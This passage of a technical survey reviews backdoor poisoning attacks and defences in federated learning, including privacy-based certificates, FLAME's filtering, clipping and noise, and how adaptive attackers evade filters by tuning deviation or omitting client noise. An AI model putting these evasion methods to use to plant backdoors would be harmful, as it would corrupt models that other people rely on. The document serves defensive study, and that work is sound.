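*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tests a radius large enough to cover a real trigger. The noise this required stopped the paper's attack, F3BA, but also greatly reduced the model's accuracy. Xie and colleagues say that CRFL generally needs less noise than a strong privacy guarantee does. The lower noise requirement depends on certifying only small changes by a restricted attacker.

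### What a certificate leaves open

Neither kind of certificate applies to a single trained model. In the example with pA = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and two malicious clients, the probability that a training run produces a model predicting B can rise from 10% to 27%. The certificate is still valid because A remains the most likely class. If a server trains once and deploys the result, the chance of a bad run is limited, but the deployed model may still come from one. With CRFL the server trains only once, but the certificate covers the vote among the noisy copies, so the server has to use that vote for its predictions.

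A certified prediction can also be wrong, because the certificate only guarantees that training without the attack would have led to the same prediction. A model that gives the same answer to every input would be stable but useless. Certified accuracy therefore counts only certified predictions that are also correct.

Both papers mainly certify predictions on clean test inputs, whereas a backdoor acts on inputs that carry the trigger. The server can also calculate a certificate for a triggered input, but it only guarantees the same prediction a clean model would make on that input. If the trigger covers part of a stop sign, a clean model might also misclassify the sign. A full guarantee against backdoors would have to cover simultaneous changes to the training data and the test input.

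### A tighter proof for centralised training

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) provides such a guarantee, and a stronger one for the same amount of noise. The guarantee covers an attacker who adds or removes up to a given number of training examples and changes the test input by up to a given distance. The defender adds noise during training and to the test input.

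The improvement comes from using more information about the noise. A single pair (ε, δ) is only one point on a curve, since the same training procedure satisfies differential privacy with a small ε and a large δ, or the reverse. The whole curve, called the privacy profile, gives the smallest valid δ for every ε, which the paper writes as δ(ε). The prediction is safe if

max[e^(−ε)(pA − δ(ε))] + max[e^(−ε)(1 − pB − δ(ε))] > 1,

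where each maximum is over all values of ε, including negative ones. The first term is the lowest value to which the attack can push the probability of A. The second does the same for the probability of any answer other than B. If they add up to more than 1, A must still be ahead of B.

In the simple example, this extends the certificate from two malicious clients to three. With ε = 0.5, δ = 0 and three malicious clients, the earlier rule allows the probability of A to fall from 0.9 to 0.2. But any probability that A loses must go to the other classes, and their combined probability of 0.1 can grow by a factor of at most e^1.5, to 0.45. The probability of A therefore stays at 0.55 or more.

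The gain is larger when training uses small random batches. Group privacy multiplies ε by the number of poisoned examples, even though most batches contain few or none of them. The 2026 analysis accounts for how many are likely to fall into each batch. It also treats each combination of added and removed examples separately and keeps the worst result, which is tighter than a single bound for all combinations.

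The paper's experiments train an image network with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 for eight passes through 50,000 images, with batches of 128 and a noise multiplier z of 3. The paper reports that at such settings each step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation z divided by the share of images in a batch. On this approximation, a prediction with pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1 is safe against 26 added or removed images, only about 0.05% of the training set. The (ε, δ) formula with δ = 0.00001 gives an ε of about 0.15 and covers only seven images.

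The experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, confirm an improvement over earlier privacy-based certificates. The paper also reports that one of these, by Liu and colleagues (2023), gave guarantees that were too strong because it did not account for how more poisoned examples can move the model further. The comparison includes a corrected version.

Deep partition aggregation, a rival method, needs no noise in training. It splits the training data into, say, 100 parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes a vote. Ten altered examples can affect at most ten of the 100 votes. The paper shows how to combine this method with noise on the test input, so that it covers changes to both the training data and the input.

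The stronger certificates still require the defender to train many models to estimate the probabilities, and according to the paper, they can reduce accuracy. They also get weaker with more training passes.

All of the paper's proofs and experiments concern centralised training. The mathematics could plausibly carry over to central differential privacy in federated learning, with clients taking the place of training examples, as the server samples clients much as DP-SGD samples examples. The paper does not work out or test that case, so its results do not yet show how many malicious clients a federated system could withstand.

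## Filtering and clipping first, so that less noise is needed

Privacy certificates need heavy noise because they cover every update a malicious client might send. If the server first discards most of the malicious updates and clips those that remain, the attacker has less influence, and less noise might be enough. In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) built a defence on this idea. They assume that the attacker knows the defence and controls fewer than half of the clients in a round. The server needs no data of its own.

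### FLAME step by step

After the n clients in a round have trained their models, the server does the following:

1. It compares the directions of all pairs of models, using the cosine distance. For models W₁ and W₂ this is 1 − (W₁ · W₂)/(‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖), which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.
2. It runs a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN, which looks for one dense group containing more than half of the models. The server discards every model outside this group and keeps the other L.
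3. It sets the clipping bound S to the median length of the updates, as Geyer and colleagues do. The median covers all n updates, including the discarded ones.
4. It clips the L remaining updates to length S and averages them.
5. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = λS to every parameter, where λ is a fixed noise factor.

The new model is therefore

w′ = w + (clip(Δ₁) + … + clip(Δ_L))/L + Z,

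where each entry of Z has standard deviation λS. Honest updates get shorter as training proceeds, so S falls, and the noise falls with it. This avoids the problem of constant noise swamping the small honest updates late in training.

Earlier filters sorted updates into a fixed number of groups, usually two. An attacker can defeat such a filter by planting several backdoors at once, because the updates for one of them may be grouped with the honest updates. FLAME treats every update outside the majority group as suspect, however many backdoors there are.

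The server has to see individual models to compare them, which conflicts with secure aggregation. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also designed a version in which two non-colluding servers each receive a random-looking share of every model and compute the result together. With 100 clients and their largest model, one round took the servers about six hours.

### The noise theorem

FLAME takes its noise factor from the classical Gaussian mechanism:

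λ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Under the theorem, an (ε, δ)-differentially private model is free of backdoors if the server adds noise with σ = λS. Nguyen and colleagues call such a model backdoor-free because of a general property of private training, which is about as likely to produce any given model from poisoned data as from honest data.

They then work out how much noise this takes. If each client's model gets its own noise level σᵢ, the noise on the average has variance

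σ² = (σ₁² + … + σₙ²)/n².

Each σᵢ should be proportional to the sensitivity sᵢ of that client's model. The server has no access to the data and cannot measure sᵢ, so the proof replaces (s₁² + … + sₙ²)/n² with S². If every sᵢ were equal to S, the correct value would be S²/n, and the replacement would overestimate the standard deviation by a factor of √n. But the proof does not limit the sensitivity of a neural network to a multiple of S.

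A second theorem explains why filtering and clipping should reduce the noise required. For a linear model with parameters w, the output on an input x is ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and x. An attack that greatly changes the length of w or the angle changes the output a lot. The filter removes models with unusual angles and clipping limits lengths, so the remaining backdoors should have lower sensitivity. The proof covers only linear models, and Nguyen and colleagues rely on experiments for neural networks.

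More seriously, the theorem sets no upper limit on ε, and a large ε allows almost any difference between the honest and the backdoored model. The theorem also leaves out how ε grows with the number of training rounds and, through group privacy, with the number of clients the attacker controls, which may be nearly half.

### The theorem against the values in use

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on next-word prediction with Reddit comments, on CIFAR-10 images, and on detecting attacks in the network traffic of household devices. The last column of the table gives the length of the noise vector over all parameters, which is λ times the square root of the number of parameters.

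| Task | λ | Stated ε | Parameters | Length of the noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | 0.001 | 4,191 | 20 million | 4.5 S |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 3,705 | 2.7 million | 1.6 S |
| Network traffic | 0.01 | 395 | 507,000 | 7.1 S |

These values of ε imply a δ between about 0.0002 and 0.0013. With the more usual δ of 0.00001, λ = 0.001 would give an ε of about 4,800. At ε = 3,705, the definition lets one record change the probability of an outcome by a factor with more than 1,600 digits. These parameters give no useful privacy protection, although the paper describes them as standard.

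They are also far outside the formula's valid range of ε below 1. For Gaussian noise with multiplier z, the logarithm of the factor by which one record changes an outcome's probability is normally distributed with mean 1/(2z²) and standard deviation 1/z. If the sensitivity really is S, then z = λ = 0.001, so the mean is 500,000 and the standard deviation is 1,000. The logarithm would exceed a limit of 3,705 practically every time. A valid guarantee with the same δ would need an ε of about 503,000.

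S overstates how far one client can move an average. If the server always kept the same 100 updates, replacing one of them with zeros would move the average by at most S/100. The multiplier would then be 0.1 for the images and 1 for the network traffic, and ε for a single round would be about 80 and 3.4 respectively. An ε of 3.4 is comparable to the privacy levels in the experiments by Naseri and colleagues, although it grows with every round. This lower sensitivity does not hold for the whole FLAME procedure, because one changed update can alter which other clients pass the filter and can shift the median.

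The theorem therefore does not explain FLAME's results. The filter, the clipping and the practical effect of the noise have to account for them.

### Attack success and accuracy

The main comparison used an attack that keeps malicious updates close to honest ones. The CIFAR-10 test had 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. The table gives attack success, with main-task accuracy in brackets.

| Task | No defence | Clipping and noise without a filter | FLAME |
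| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | 100% (22.6%) | 14.0% (18.9%) | 0% (22.3%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.9% (89.8%) | 0% (78.9%) | 0% (91.9%) |
| Network traffic | 100% (100%) | 14.8% (82.3%) | 0% (99.8%) |

Without any attack, ordinary training reached 22.7%, 92.2% and 100%, so FLAME lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on each task. Clipping and noise alone lost between about 4 and 18 points, but the table includes only one setting of this simpler defence for each task, and other settings might do better.

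FLAME also did well against other attacks on CIFAR-10, though it reduced accuracy more in some cases. Against the rare-input attack of Wang and colleagues, attack success fell from 42.8% to 4.0% and accuracy from 84.3% to 79.3%. Against a trigger divided among clients, attack success fell from 93.8% to 3.2%, and accuracy rose from 57.4% to 76.2% because the attack had damaged the undefended model.

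The results depend on an honest majority. Nguyen and colleagues varied the malicious share from 25% to 60% and found that the defence failed above 50%, when the attacker's models form the largest group of similar models.

### What each step contributes

One experiment on the network traffic added the steps one at a time, with 40 of the 100 clients malicious. The noise levels here are fixed values of σ. The entries again show attack success, with accuracy in brackets.

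| σ | Noise only | Filter and noise | Filter, clipping and noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100% (100%) | 0% (80.5%) | 0% (100%) |
| 0.08 | 3.5% (66.7%) | 0% (66.7%) | 0% (100%) |
| 0.10 | 0% (54.2%) | 0% (66.1%) | 0% (87.6%) |

Noise alone stopped the backdoor completely only at σ = 0.10, where accuracy fell by almost half. With the filter, attack success was zero at a tenth of that noise. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that filtering and clipping each lower the noise required. The table supports this for the filter but can't show it for clipping, because attack success was already zero at the smallest σ they tried. Clipping did improve accuracy, though it is not obvious why accuracy should recover so much at the same noise level.

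The table also has no row for σ = 0, and the paper never tests filtering and clipping without noise, so we can't tell whether FLAME needs noise at all. In the main tests on this dataset and on Reddit, every model that passed the filter was benign, which left no malicious updates for the noise to counteract.

The CIFAR-10 test is more informative, because about 14% of the models that passed the filter were malicious and attack success was still zero. Nguyen and colleagues credit the noise. If those clients all pushed in one direction at full length, they would move the average by 0.14 S, about 140 times the noise's standard deviation of 0.001 S in that direction, so masking cannot explain the result. The noise could still have broken a fragile backdoor, since its total length exceeds that of any possible average of clipped updates. Clipping alone may also have been enough to stop the attack.

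Clipping and noise together can stop an attack that gets past the filter. In another test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious and made their models hard to tell from honest ones. About two thirds of the models that passed the filter were malicious. Adding clipping and noise to the filter cut attack success from 100% to 0% and raised accuracy from 92% to 100%. The filter also missed malicious models on CIFAR-10 when each client had images of only one class, but the full defence again held attack success at zero, with 91.0% accuracy. Neither test separates the effect of clipping from that of noise.

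Nguyen and colleagues tested clipping bounds separately on the network traffic. A fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the attack but reduced accuracy to zero. A fixed bound of 10 let the attack succeed completely once malicious clients had poisoned at least 35% of their data. Using the median as the bound stopped the attack and kept accuracy high. On CIFAR-10, a simpler combination of a two-group filter, a fixed bound of 1 and noise of 0.01 left attack success at 51.9%, with 60.2% accuracy. Combining filtering, clipping and noise is therefore not enough, and the way FLAME chooses its groups and bounds matters.

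The filter does harm that average accuracy can hide. On Reddit and CIFAR-10, more than three quarters of the models it discarded came from honest clients. Clients with unusual data are the most likely to fall outside the majority group, and they are also the clients that noise harms most. Another weakness is that the filter relies on angles, which change when clients add noise to their own models.

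### Successors with different filters

*Defending against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Using Differential Privacy* (Tan, Li and Shin, 2025) replaces the angle test with a test of what each model retains from earlier training. The server takes 800 images from an unrelated dataset, gives them random labels and trains the global model on them before sending it out. Ordinary training should erase these labels from a client's model, but training on a backdoor tends to preserve them, because backdoor images are also unlike the normal images of their assigned class. The server discards any returned model that still scores above 95% on the unrelated images assigned to any one class, then adds noise according to FLAME's formula.

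In each test, one of ten clients was malicious and attacked for 250 rounds, and the clients had very different data.

| Dataset | Backdoor | Attack success | Main-task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel pattern | 12.6% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rare inputs | 9.3% | 78.8% |
| FEMNIST | Pixel pattern | 7.4% | 86.1% |
| FEMNIST | Rare inputs | 3.1% | 85.3% |

Most of the other defences that Tan and colleagues tried, including FLAME, could not reliably detect the malicious updates in this setting. They also varied the noise on CIFAR-10 and found that removing the backdoor took much less noise after filtering. Without a filter, the noise needed to remove it sharply reduced accuracy. They acknowledge that their filter should work poorly when backdoor inputs look like ordinary members of the attacker's class. Their method also relies on FLAME's unproven assumption about sensitivity,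 because it reuses FLAME's formula.

In *FedAMM*, Gai, Wang and colleagues address the case in which most clients are malicious. They found that the cosine distances between whole models were small, at most about 0.1, which makes clustering difficult. Their server first compresses the models to a few dimensions in which the differences are larger, then sorts them into several groups. To choose a group, it lists the parameters that matter most and least in each model and compares the lists. When malicious clients are in the majority, their lists resemble one another more than those of honest clients do, so the server keeps the group whose lists are least similar.

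The server clips the chosen updates to their median length B and adds noise only to the layers that changed least since the previous round, which Gai and colleagues expect to matter least for accuracy. They calculate the noise level from a sensitivity of 2B/n, where n is the number of updates in the group. This sensitivity is correct for swapping one update in a fixed group. For the same ε, FLAME's formula requires n/2 times as much noise.

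With 80% of clients malicious, attack success was 1.14% on MNIST digits, 0.28% on clothing images and 5.53% on CIFAR-10. With 90% malicious, it was 3.01% on MNIST. Against FLAME and most other defences, attack success on MNIST exceeded 99% once more than half of the clients were malicious. These results are for one kind of attack, in which an attacker who does not know the defence puts a small patch in the corner of the image. This matters because the filter relies on malicious models resembling one another.

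FedAMM adds no noise to some layers, so it is not differentially private, although Gai and colleagues state that it is. A client's update also changes those layers, and anyone who sees their exact values can detect the change. Differential privacy would require noise on every layer that depends on the clients' data.

They also give a bound on the probability that a backdoor still works:

P(backdoor works) ≤ exp(−(τ − μ)²/(2σ²)).

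Here τ is the activation level that triggers the backdoor, and μ is the level that a clean model would produce. The bound gets weaker as σ increases, whereas a bound for a noise-based defence should get stronger. It assumes that the model's average response is already below τ, so it only limits the chance that noise pushes a clean model above τ.

### Large and small deviations

All of these filters look for malicious updates that stand out, so an attacker who knows the filter can try to avoid standing out. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, organise backdoor defences around this problem. They define the deviation of an attack as

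D = ‖E[average honest update] − E[average malicious update]‖,

where E is the expected value.

Filters, clipping and robust averaging work best when D is large, because the malicious updates are then easy to recognise or clipping removes most of their length. Such a defence stops attacks with D above some threshold D₁. Other defences repair the model after averaging, for example by training it further on a small clean dataset. They work best when D is small, because removing a strongly planted backdoor takes so much further training that the model loses accuracy. Such a repair stops attacks with D below some threshold D₂.

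If D₂ is smaller than D₁, an attacker can get past both defences by choosing a deviation between the two values. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that for some pairs of defences D₂ is at least as large as D₁, so no such deviation exists. They support the theory with informal arguments and experiments.

Noise does not fit neatly into either category. Like a repair, it changes the model after averaging, but unlike training on clean data, it does not move the model towards correct answers. Fenaux and colleagues describe the noise in FLAME as protection against attacks by few clients, and consider FLAME still vulnerable to small deviations by a larger number of clients. This is consistent with the ratio of push to noise, which grows in proportion to the number of malicious clients that pass the filter.

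They tested this with an attacker who sees all honest updates before sending its own and knows the defence and its settings. They designed attacks for 13 defences and say that at most four malicious clients out of 20 are enough to break them. They tested only seven of the defences and expect the other six to fail for similar reasons. The table gives their main results on CIFAR-10, with accuracy in brackets. A defence counts as broken when attack success exceeds 50%.

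| Defence | Malicious clients needed to break it | Attack success with 8 malicious | After adding clean fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAME | 2 | 98.3% (80.1%) | Not broken by 8: 13.7% (74.9%) |
| Krum | 1 | 100.0% (79.9%) | Not broken by 8: 26.9% (76.0%) |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 99.3% (78.6%) | Not broken by 8: 35.5% (79.6%) |
| Clipping | 1 | 100.0% (86.3%) | Broken by 4: 67.9% (83.5%) |
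| Median of means | 2 | 100.0% (84.3%) | Broken by 2: 84.7% (79.1%) |

Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Metrics keeps the 30% of models that look most normal on three measures of distance. Two malicious clients raised attack success against FLAME to 55.6%, only just above the threshold. It took four malicious clients to break FLAME when data differed between clients, and eight on MNIST.

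Fine-tuning alone failed against a single malicious client, but fine-tuning combined with FLAME resisted the attack in every setting. With eight malicious clients, attack success against the combination was 12.6% on the uneven data and 21.8% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the combination was about five percentage points less accurate than FLAME alone under the same attack. It also requires clean data at the server, which FLAME was designed not to need. Fenaux and colleagues used 2,000 clean images, slightly fewer than an average client held.

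These experiments give little evidence that the noise was responsible for the defence's success. Krum and Multi-Metrics add no noise, yet each also resisted the attacks in every setting when combined with fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, FLAME had the lowest attack success on CIFAR-10, but Krum had lower attack success than FLAME on MNIST.

The claim that the combinations withstand a worst-case attacker is also less certain than the results suggest. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on the filter is also the best attack on the filter plus fine-tuning, because in both cases the attacker does best with the largest deviation that still passes the filter. This assumes that their attacks on the filters are the best possible, and that only the size of the deviation determines whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could remove one backdoor more easily than another with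 the same deviation, so an attacker who took this into account might do better.

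## Noise that hides malicious updates from detection

Filters like the one in FLAME work only if honest updates resemble one another more than they resemble malicious ones. If clients add noise to their own updates, as in local differential privacy, most of what the server receives may be noise. The noise weakens the backdoor, but it also makes malicious updates harder to find.

### Angles and distances between noisy updates

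Suppose two clients compute updates Δ₁ and Δ₂, each of length L, and c is the cosine of the angle between them. Before sending its update, each client adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to all d parameters. The server then measures the cosine

(Δ₁ + Z₁) · (Δ₂ + Z₂) / (‖Δ₁ + Z₁‖ ‖Δ₂ + Z₂‖).

The numerator is Δ₁ · Δ₂, or cL², plus three products that contain noise and have mean zero. In the denominator the noise does not average out, because it makes both updates longer. The square of each length is about L² + dσ², so the measured cosine is about

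c / (1 + dσ²/L²).

The noise products in the numerator also make the cosine vary randomly from pair to pair, by about 1/√d when the noise vectors are long. In the table's example, the model has a million parameters and each update has length 1. Before noise is added, the cosine is 0.9 between two malicious updates and 0.3 between two honest ones.

| σ on each update | Length of the noise | Cosine, malicious pair | Cosine, honest pair | Random variation |
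| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.00009 | 0.00003 | 0.001 |

At σ = 0.01, all the updates are within a degree of perpendicular to each other, although a sensitive test could still tell the two kinds of pair apart. At σ = 0.1, the difference between the two kinds is far smaller than the random variation. With a million parameters, random variation hides the difference once the noise is roughly 30 times as long as the update.

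The same is true of distances. At σ = 0.1, the noise contributes about 2dσ², or 20,000, to the squared distance between any two updates, and this contribution varies by about 28. The difference between the updates before noise adds only 0.2 for the malicious pair and 1.4 for the honest pair. Every update is therefore about 141 away from every other.

The model can still learn from noisy updates because averaging shrinks independent noise and preserves what the updates have in common. A backdoor that several malicious clients share survives averaging for the same reason.

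Li and colleagues measured these angles and distances in federated training. Without noise, malicious updates pointed in similar directions and lay close together, while honest updates formed a looser group. When all clients added noise, the cosines for every kind of pair clustered near zero and the ranges of distances overlapped.

### Attackers who leave out the noise

An attacker with full control of a device can skip the noise. Naseri and colleagues tested this case with local noise and found that the backdoor succeeded more often when only honest clients added noise than when nobody did. With 30 malicious clients out of 100, main-task accuracy also fell, from about 96% to 76% on EMNIST and from about 90% to 73% on CIFAR-10.

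Their explanation is that private training restricts the models an honest client can reach, so a client that trains without those restrictions can influence the average more.

Clipping probably accounts for part of this. DP-SGD clips honest clients' gradients during local training, which shrinks the component their updates share, while a malicious client's update keeps its full length. Noise also makes honest training less precise, so honest updates should correct the backdoor more slowly. Local noise doesn't limit the size of an update, so an attacker can send one of any size unless the server also clips updates.

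But an attacker who skips the noise stands out. In the example with σ = 0.1, two malicious updates without noise are 0.45 apart. Each is about 100 from every honest update, and the honest updates are about 141 from one another.

A filter that looks for unusually similar updates should find the attackers easily, but one that discards outliers may remove the honest clients' updates and keep the malicious ones, because the noise has turned the honest clients into the outliers.

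### Filters against both kinds of attacker

Li and colleagues compared attackers who add the noise with attackers who skip it. Those who add it control their training data but cannot switch off the privacy software on their devices. In the main tests, the server picked 30 of 120 clients per round, and six of the 30 were malicious. The backdoor was a white square near the top right corner of an image.

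A filter that discards updates at random may also reduce attack success, so attack success alone cannot show whether a filter recognises attackers. Li and colleagues therefore also report the share of malicious updates and the share of honest updates that each filter keeps.

The table gives results on MNIST digits at ε = 1, with data that differed between clients. DeepSight compares how the clients' models behave on auxiliary data. The version of Krum used here keeps several updates and discards those with the largest total distance from the others.

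| Filter | Attackers add noise: attack success (accuracy) | Malicious / honest updates kept | Attackers skip noise: attack success (accuracy) | Malicious / honest updates kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.3% (79.3%) | All | 99.7% (83.4%) | All |
| DeepSight | 83.5% (78.9%) | 100% / 100% | 13.3% (82.4%) | 4% / 100% |
| FLAME | 65.2% (55.4%) | 41% / 56% | 12.8% (64.5%) | 2% / 66% |
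| Krum | 41.9% (64.8%) | 41% / 56% | 100.0% (77.4%) | 98% / 42% |

DeepSight removed almost all of the attackers who did not add the noise to their updates and none of those who did. FLAME also caught the attackers who left the noise out. When attackers added it, FLAME discarded almost half of the honest updates, and accuracy fell by 24 percentage points while attack success fell by only 12.

Without noise, Krum kept nearly every malicious update and fewer than half of the honest ones. This is expected because the malicious updates are close to one another and closer to the honest updates than the honest updates are to each other, so their total distances are the smallest.

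When the attackers added noise, FLAME and Krum each kept about 16 of the 30 updates. About 15% of those were malicious, compared with 20% before filtering, so both filters slightly favoured honest clients. Attack success still differed by 23 points between the two defences, although FLAME also clips updates and adds its own noise. Differences of this size between single table entries may therefore have little to do with how well a filter recognises attackers.

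Li and colleagues conclude that existing filters offer little extra protection once all clients add noise. This holds for DeepSight, and FLAME's small gain in protection came with a large loss of accuracy. It holds less well for Krum, which cut attack success from 77% to 42%, although accuracy fell by more than 14 points.

### When the noise is too weak to hide the attack

The masking depends on the amount of noise. At ε = 10, FLAME kept only 10% of the noisy malicious updates and 76% of the honest ones. The attack succeeded 13.2% of the time, and accuracy was 89.0%. But without a filter, the attack succeeded 96.9% of the time at the same ε, so the noise itself gave almost no protection.

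FreqFed, a filter that groups updates by their frequency components, improved sooner as the noise decreased. It kept 42% of the noisy malicious updates at ε = 1 but only 7% at ε = 5, where attack success was 12.1%. The cosine formula helps to explain this drop. When noise makes up most of an update, the ratio of the similarity between two updates to its random variation is inversely proportional to the square of the noise. Li and colleagues used a noise multiplier of 45.2 at ε = 1 and 10.7 at ε = 5, so this ratio is about 18 times as large at ε = 5.

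Detection also depends on how data is distributed among clients. When every client had a similar mix of digits, at ε = 5, FLAME and FreqFed each kept only 2% of the noisy malicious updates and 67% of the honest ones. Attack success was 11.0% with FLAME and 9.4% with FreqFed, and accuracy was above 91% with both. Honest updates are more alike when clients have similar data, so a majority group is easier to find through moderate noise.

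The number of attackers mattered too. With uneven data and ε = 5, attackers who added the noise had the following success:

| Malicious clients among 30 | Attack success, no filter | Attack success with FLAME | Malicious updates FLAME kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40.9% | 13.5% | 18% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 30.4% | 29% |
| 6 | 96.6% | 69.3% | 37% |

Client noise and filtering worked reasonably well together against two attackers. With six attackers, the noise no longer suppressed the backdoor, and the filter let more of the malicious updates through.

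On tweets, FLAME kept 1% of the noisy malicious updates at every privacy level Li and colleagues tried. However, the resulting classifier was right only 54–57% of the time on a two-class task, so this is weak evidence that FLAME is a useful defence.

Very heavy noise makes attack success hard to interpret. At ε = 0.5 on MNIST, with all clients adding noise and no filter, attack success was 99.96% and accuracy was 11.35%. Ones make up exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test set (1,135 of 10,000 images), so the model probably classified almost every image as a one, and one was probably also the attacker's target class.

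The image experiments on CIFAR-10 have a related weakness. Li and colleagues relaxed ε to 20 to preserve accuracy, but a model trained under attack without a filter still reached only about 27%, and few operators would deploy a model that inaccurate even if it had no backdoor.

Despite these limits, the study shows that attackers who coordinate can pass the filters while keeping most of the backdoor's strength. Their attack success averaged 90.3% against the six filters.

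### Adding noise at the server as well

As a possible remedy, the server could add strong noise of its own after averaging. In a test on MNIST with coordinated attackers, this cut attack success from 99.91% to 42.45%, but accuracy fell from 88.24% to 11.18%. Random guessing among ten classes would be about as accurate, so the lower attack success is weak evidence of how well the noise removes a backdoor from a working model.

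Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the two layers of noise on honest updates, one from the client and one from the server. The test therefore does not show how central differential privacy performs by itself. If only the server adds noise, no client noise hides malicious updates, and the server can filter the updates before adding noise. But clients must then trust the server with their unprotected updates, which local noise is meant to avoid. Secure aggregation would protect the updates but prevent the server from filtering them.

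### A majority vote with noise

In *Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Kerkouche, Ács and Castelluccia (2020) had already found a conflict between privacy noise and robustness in a scheme without a filter. Each client sends only a plus or a minus for every parameter, as a vote on which way to move it. The server then moves each parameter by a small fixed step in the direction of the majority. A malicious client cannot gain influence by enlarging its update, because it has only one vote per parameter.

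Kerkouche and colleagues tested a scheme in which clients send votes to the server, and it withstood backdoors better than ordinary federated averaging. In the private version, every client adds a share of noise to its votes and encrypts the result, so the server learns only the noisy totals. The researchers report that this version was more vulnerable to backdoors and to attacks on overall accuracy. They say the noise conceals the attacks, and suggest there may be a fundamental trade-off between differential privacy and robustness.

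The server never examines individual updates here, so hiding malicious ones from a filter cannot be the reason. A calculation suggests another mechanism. Suppose 100 clients vote on a model with a million parameters. At σ = 1, which Kerkouche and colleagues equate with an ε of about 0.2, the noise on each vote total has a standard deviation of 1,000.

Suppose 80 honest clients vote to raise a parameter and 20 malicious clients vote to lower it. Without noise, the parameter always rises by the full step, as it would if all 100 voted to raise it. With noise, it rises in 52.4% of rounds, compared with 54.0% if all 100 agree, so the attackers reduce its average movement by 40%. Noise gives the minority this influence because each vote now changes the probability that the parameter rises.

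### Theory on privacy and robust averaging

Robust averaging rules such as Krum provably limit the harm from malicious updates of any kind under certain conditions. The proofs generally require honest updates to differ little from their average, relative to the size of that average. Client noise makes this harder to satisfy because it has a length of about σ√d, where σ is its standard deviation per parameter and d is the number of parameters.

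Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* that simply adding privacy noise to robust averaging makes the guarantees depend so heavily on the number of parameters that training large models becomes impractical. Their result concerns what can be proved about arbitrary attacks, so it does not show that a particular backdoor will succeed.

In *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023), Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proved a lower limit on the error of any method that protects honest clients' data and tolerates a given share of malicious clients. They also designed an averaging rule for high-dimensional updates whose error comes close to this limit. Better averaging can therefore recover some of the accuracy that the simple combination loses, but it cannot remove the trade-off.

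### Filtering something other than one noisy update

Noise interferes less with detection if the server compares shorter lists of numbers. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that filters clients by how the model represents their data internally. Each client averages the values that a late layer of the network produces for its examples from the class the attacker is thought to be targeting, and sends this average to the server. The server projects the averages onto a few directions and discards the clients that look most abnormal.

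Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 100 across a million parameters, but only about 1 across 100 numbers. A filter on these averages may therefore tolerate client noise better than one on whole updates. But the defence assumes that malicious clients manipulate only their data and otherwise follow the protocol, perhaps because trusted hardware enforces it. An attacker who can skip the noise could also send a false average.

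Wang, Hayase and colleagues also show why a filter that misses a few attackers is not enough in long training. With 3% of clients malicious on EMNIST, attack success eventually approached 100% in runs of 12,000 rounds under every rival defence they tested, including FLAME, CRFL, and clipping with noise. Any noise that helps malicious updates get past a filter should make the attack succeed sooner.

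The proposed solution is to train a second model only on the clients that pass the filter, and to stop before it learns the backdoor. The second model decides whenever the main model predicts the suspected target class, and the main model handles all other predictions. Stopping early works only if few malicious clients remain after filtering. With 3% malicious clients, the model reached 99% accuracy while attack success was still at most 1%, but with 25% it learned the backdoor before the main task.

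In *DP-BREM*, Gu, Li and Xiong (2025) change both what the server compares and when noise is added. The server keeps a running average of each client's updates over many rounds, called client momentum, and applies robust averaging to the clients' momentums. The running average shrinks random differences between honest updates, but not a malicious push in a constant direction. If each new update has a weight of 10%, independent variation shrinks by a factor of about 4.4.

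The server adds the privacy noise only after the robust averaging, so the noise cannot hide malicious clients from that step. This version requires a trusted server, but a second version, DP-BREM+, removes that requirement with cryptographic protocols that let the clients generate the noise jointly and keep individual updates secret from the server.

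## What the noise costs in accuracy

Clipping reduces accuracy by shifting the average of the honest updates in the same way every time, which is a bias, while noise adds variance by scattering each round's result around the average without changing its expected value. Das, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives* that the clipping bound C sets the tradeoff between bias and variance. A higher C reduces the bias, but the variance of noise calibrated to a privacy guarantee grows with C².

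*Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of the bias from clipping, with one parameter x and three honest clients. The clients take one step per round, and their gradients are x − 4, 4x − 2 and 36x + 6. Without clipping, training settles where the gradients add up to zero, at x = 0, which is the best value for the clients as a whole. If the server clips each gradient to a size of at most 1, training settles at x = 0.5, where the gradients are −3.5, 0 and 24 before clipping and −1, 0 and 1 after it, so they cancel out.

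If all updates have the same length, clipping shortens them equally and only slows learning, which a higher server learning rate can offset. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (2019), Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues retuned the server learning rate for every clipping setting. Clipping without noise then improved results on three of their six tasks and made them slightly worse on two.

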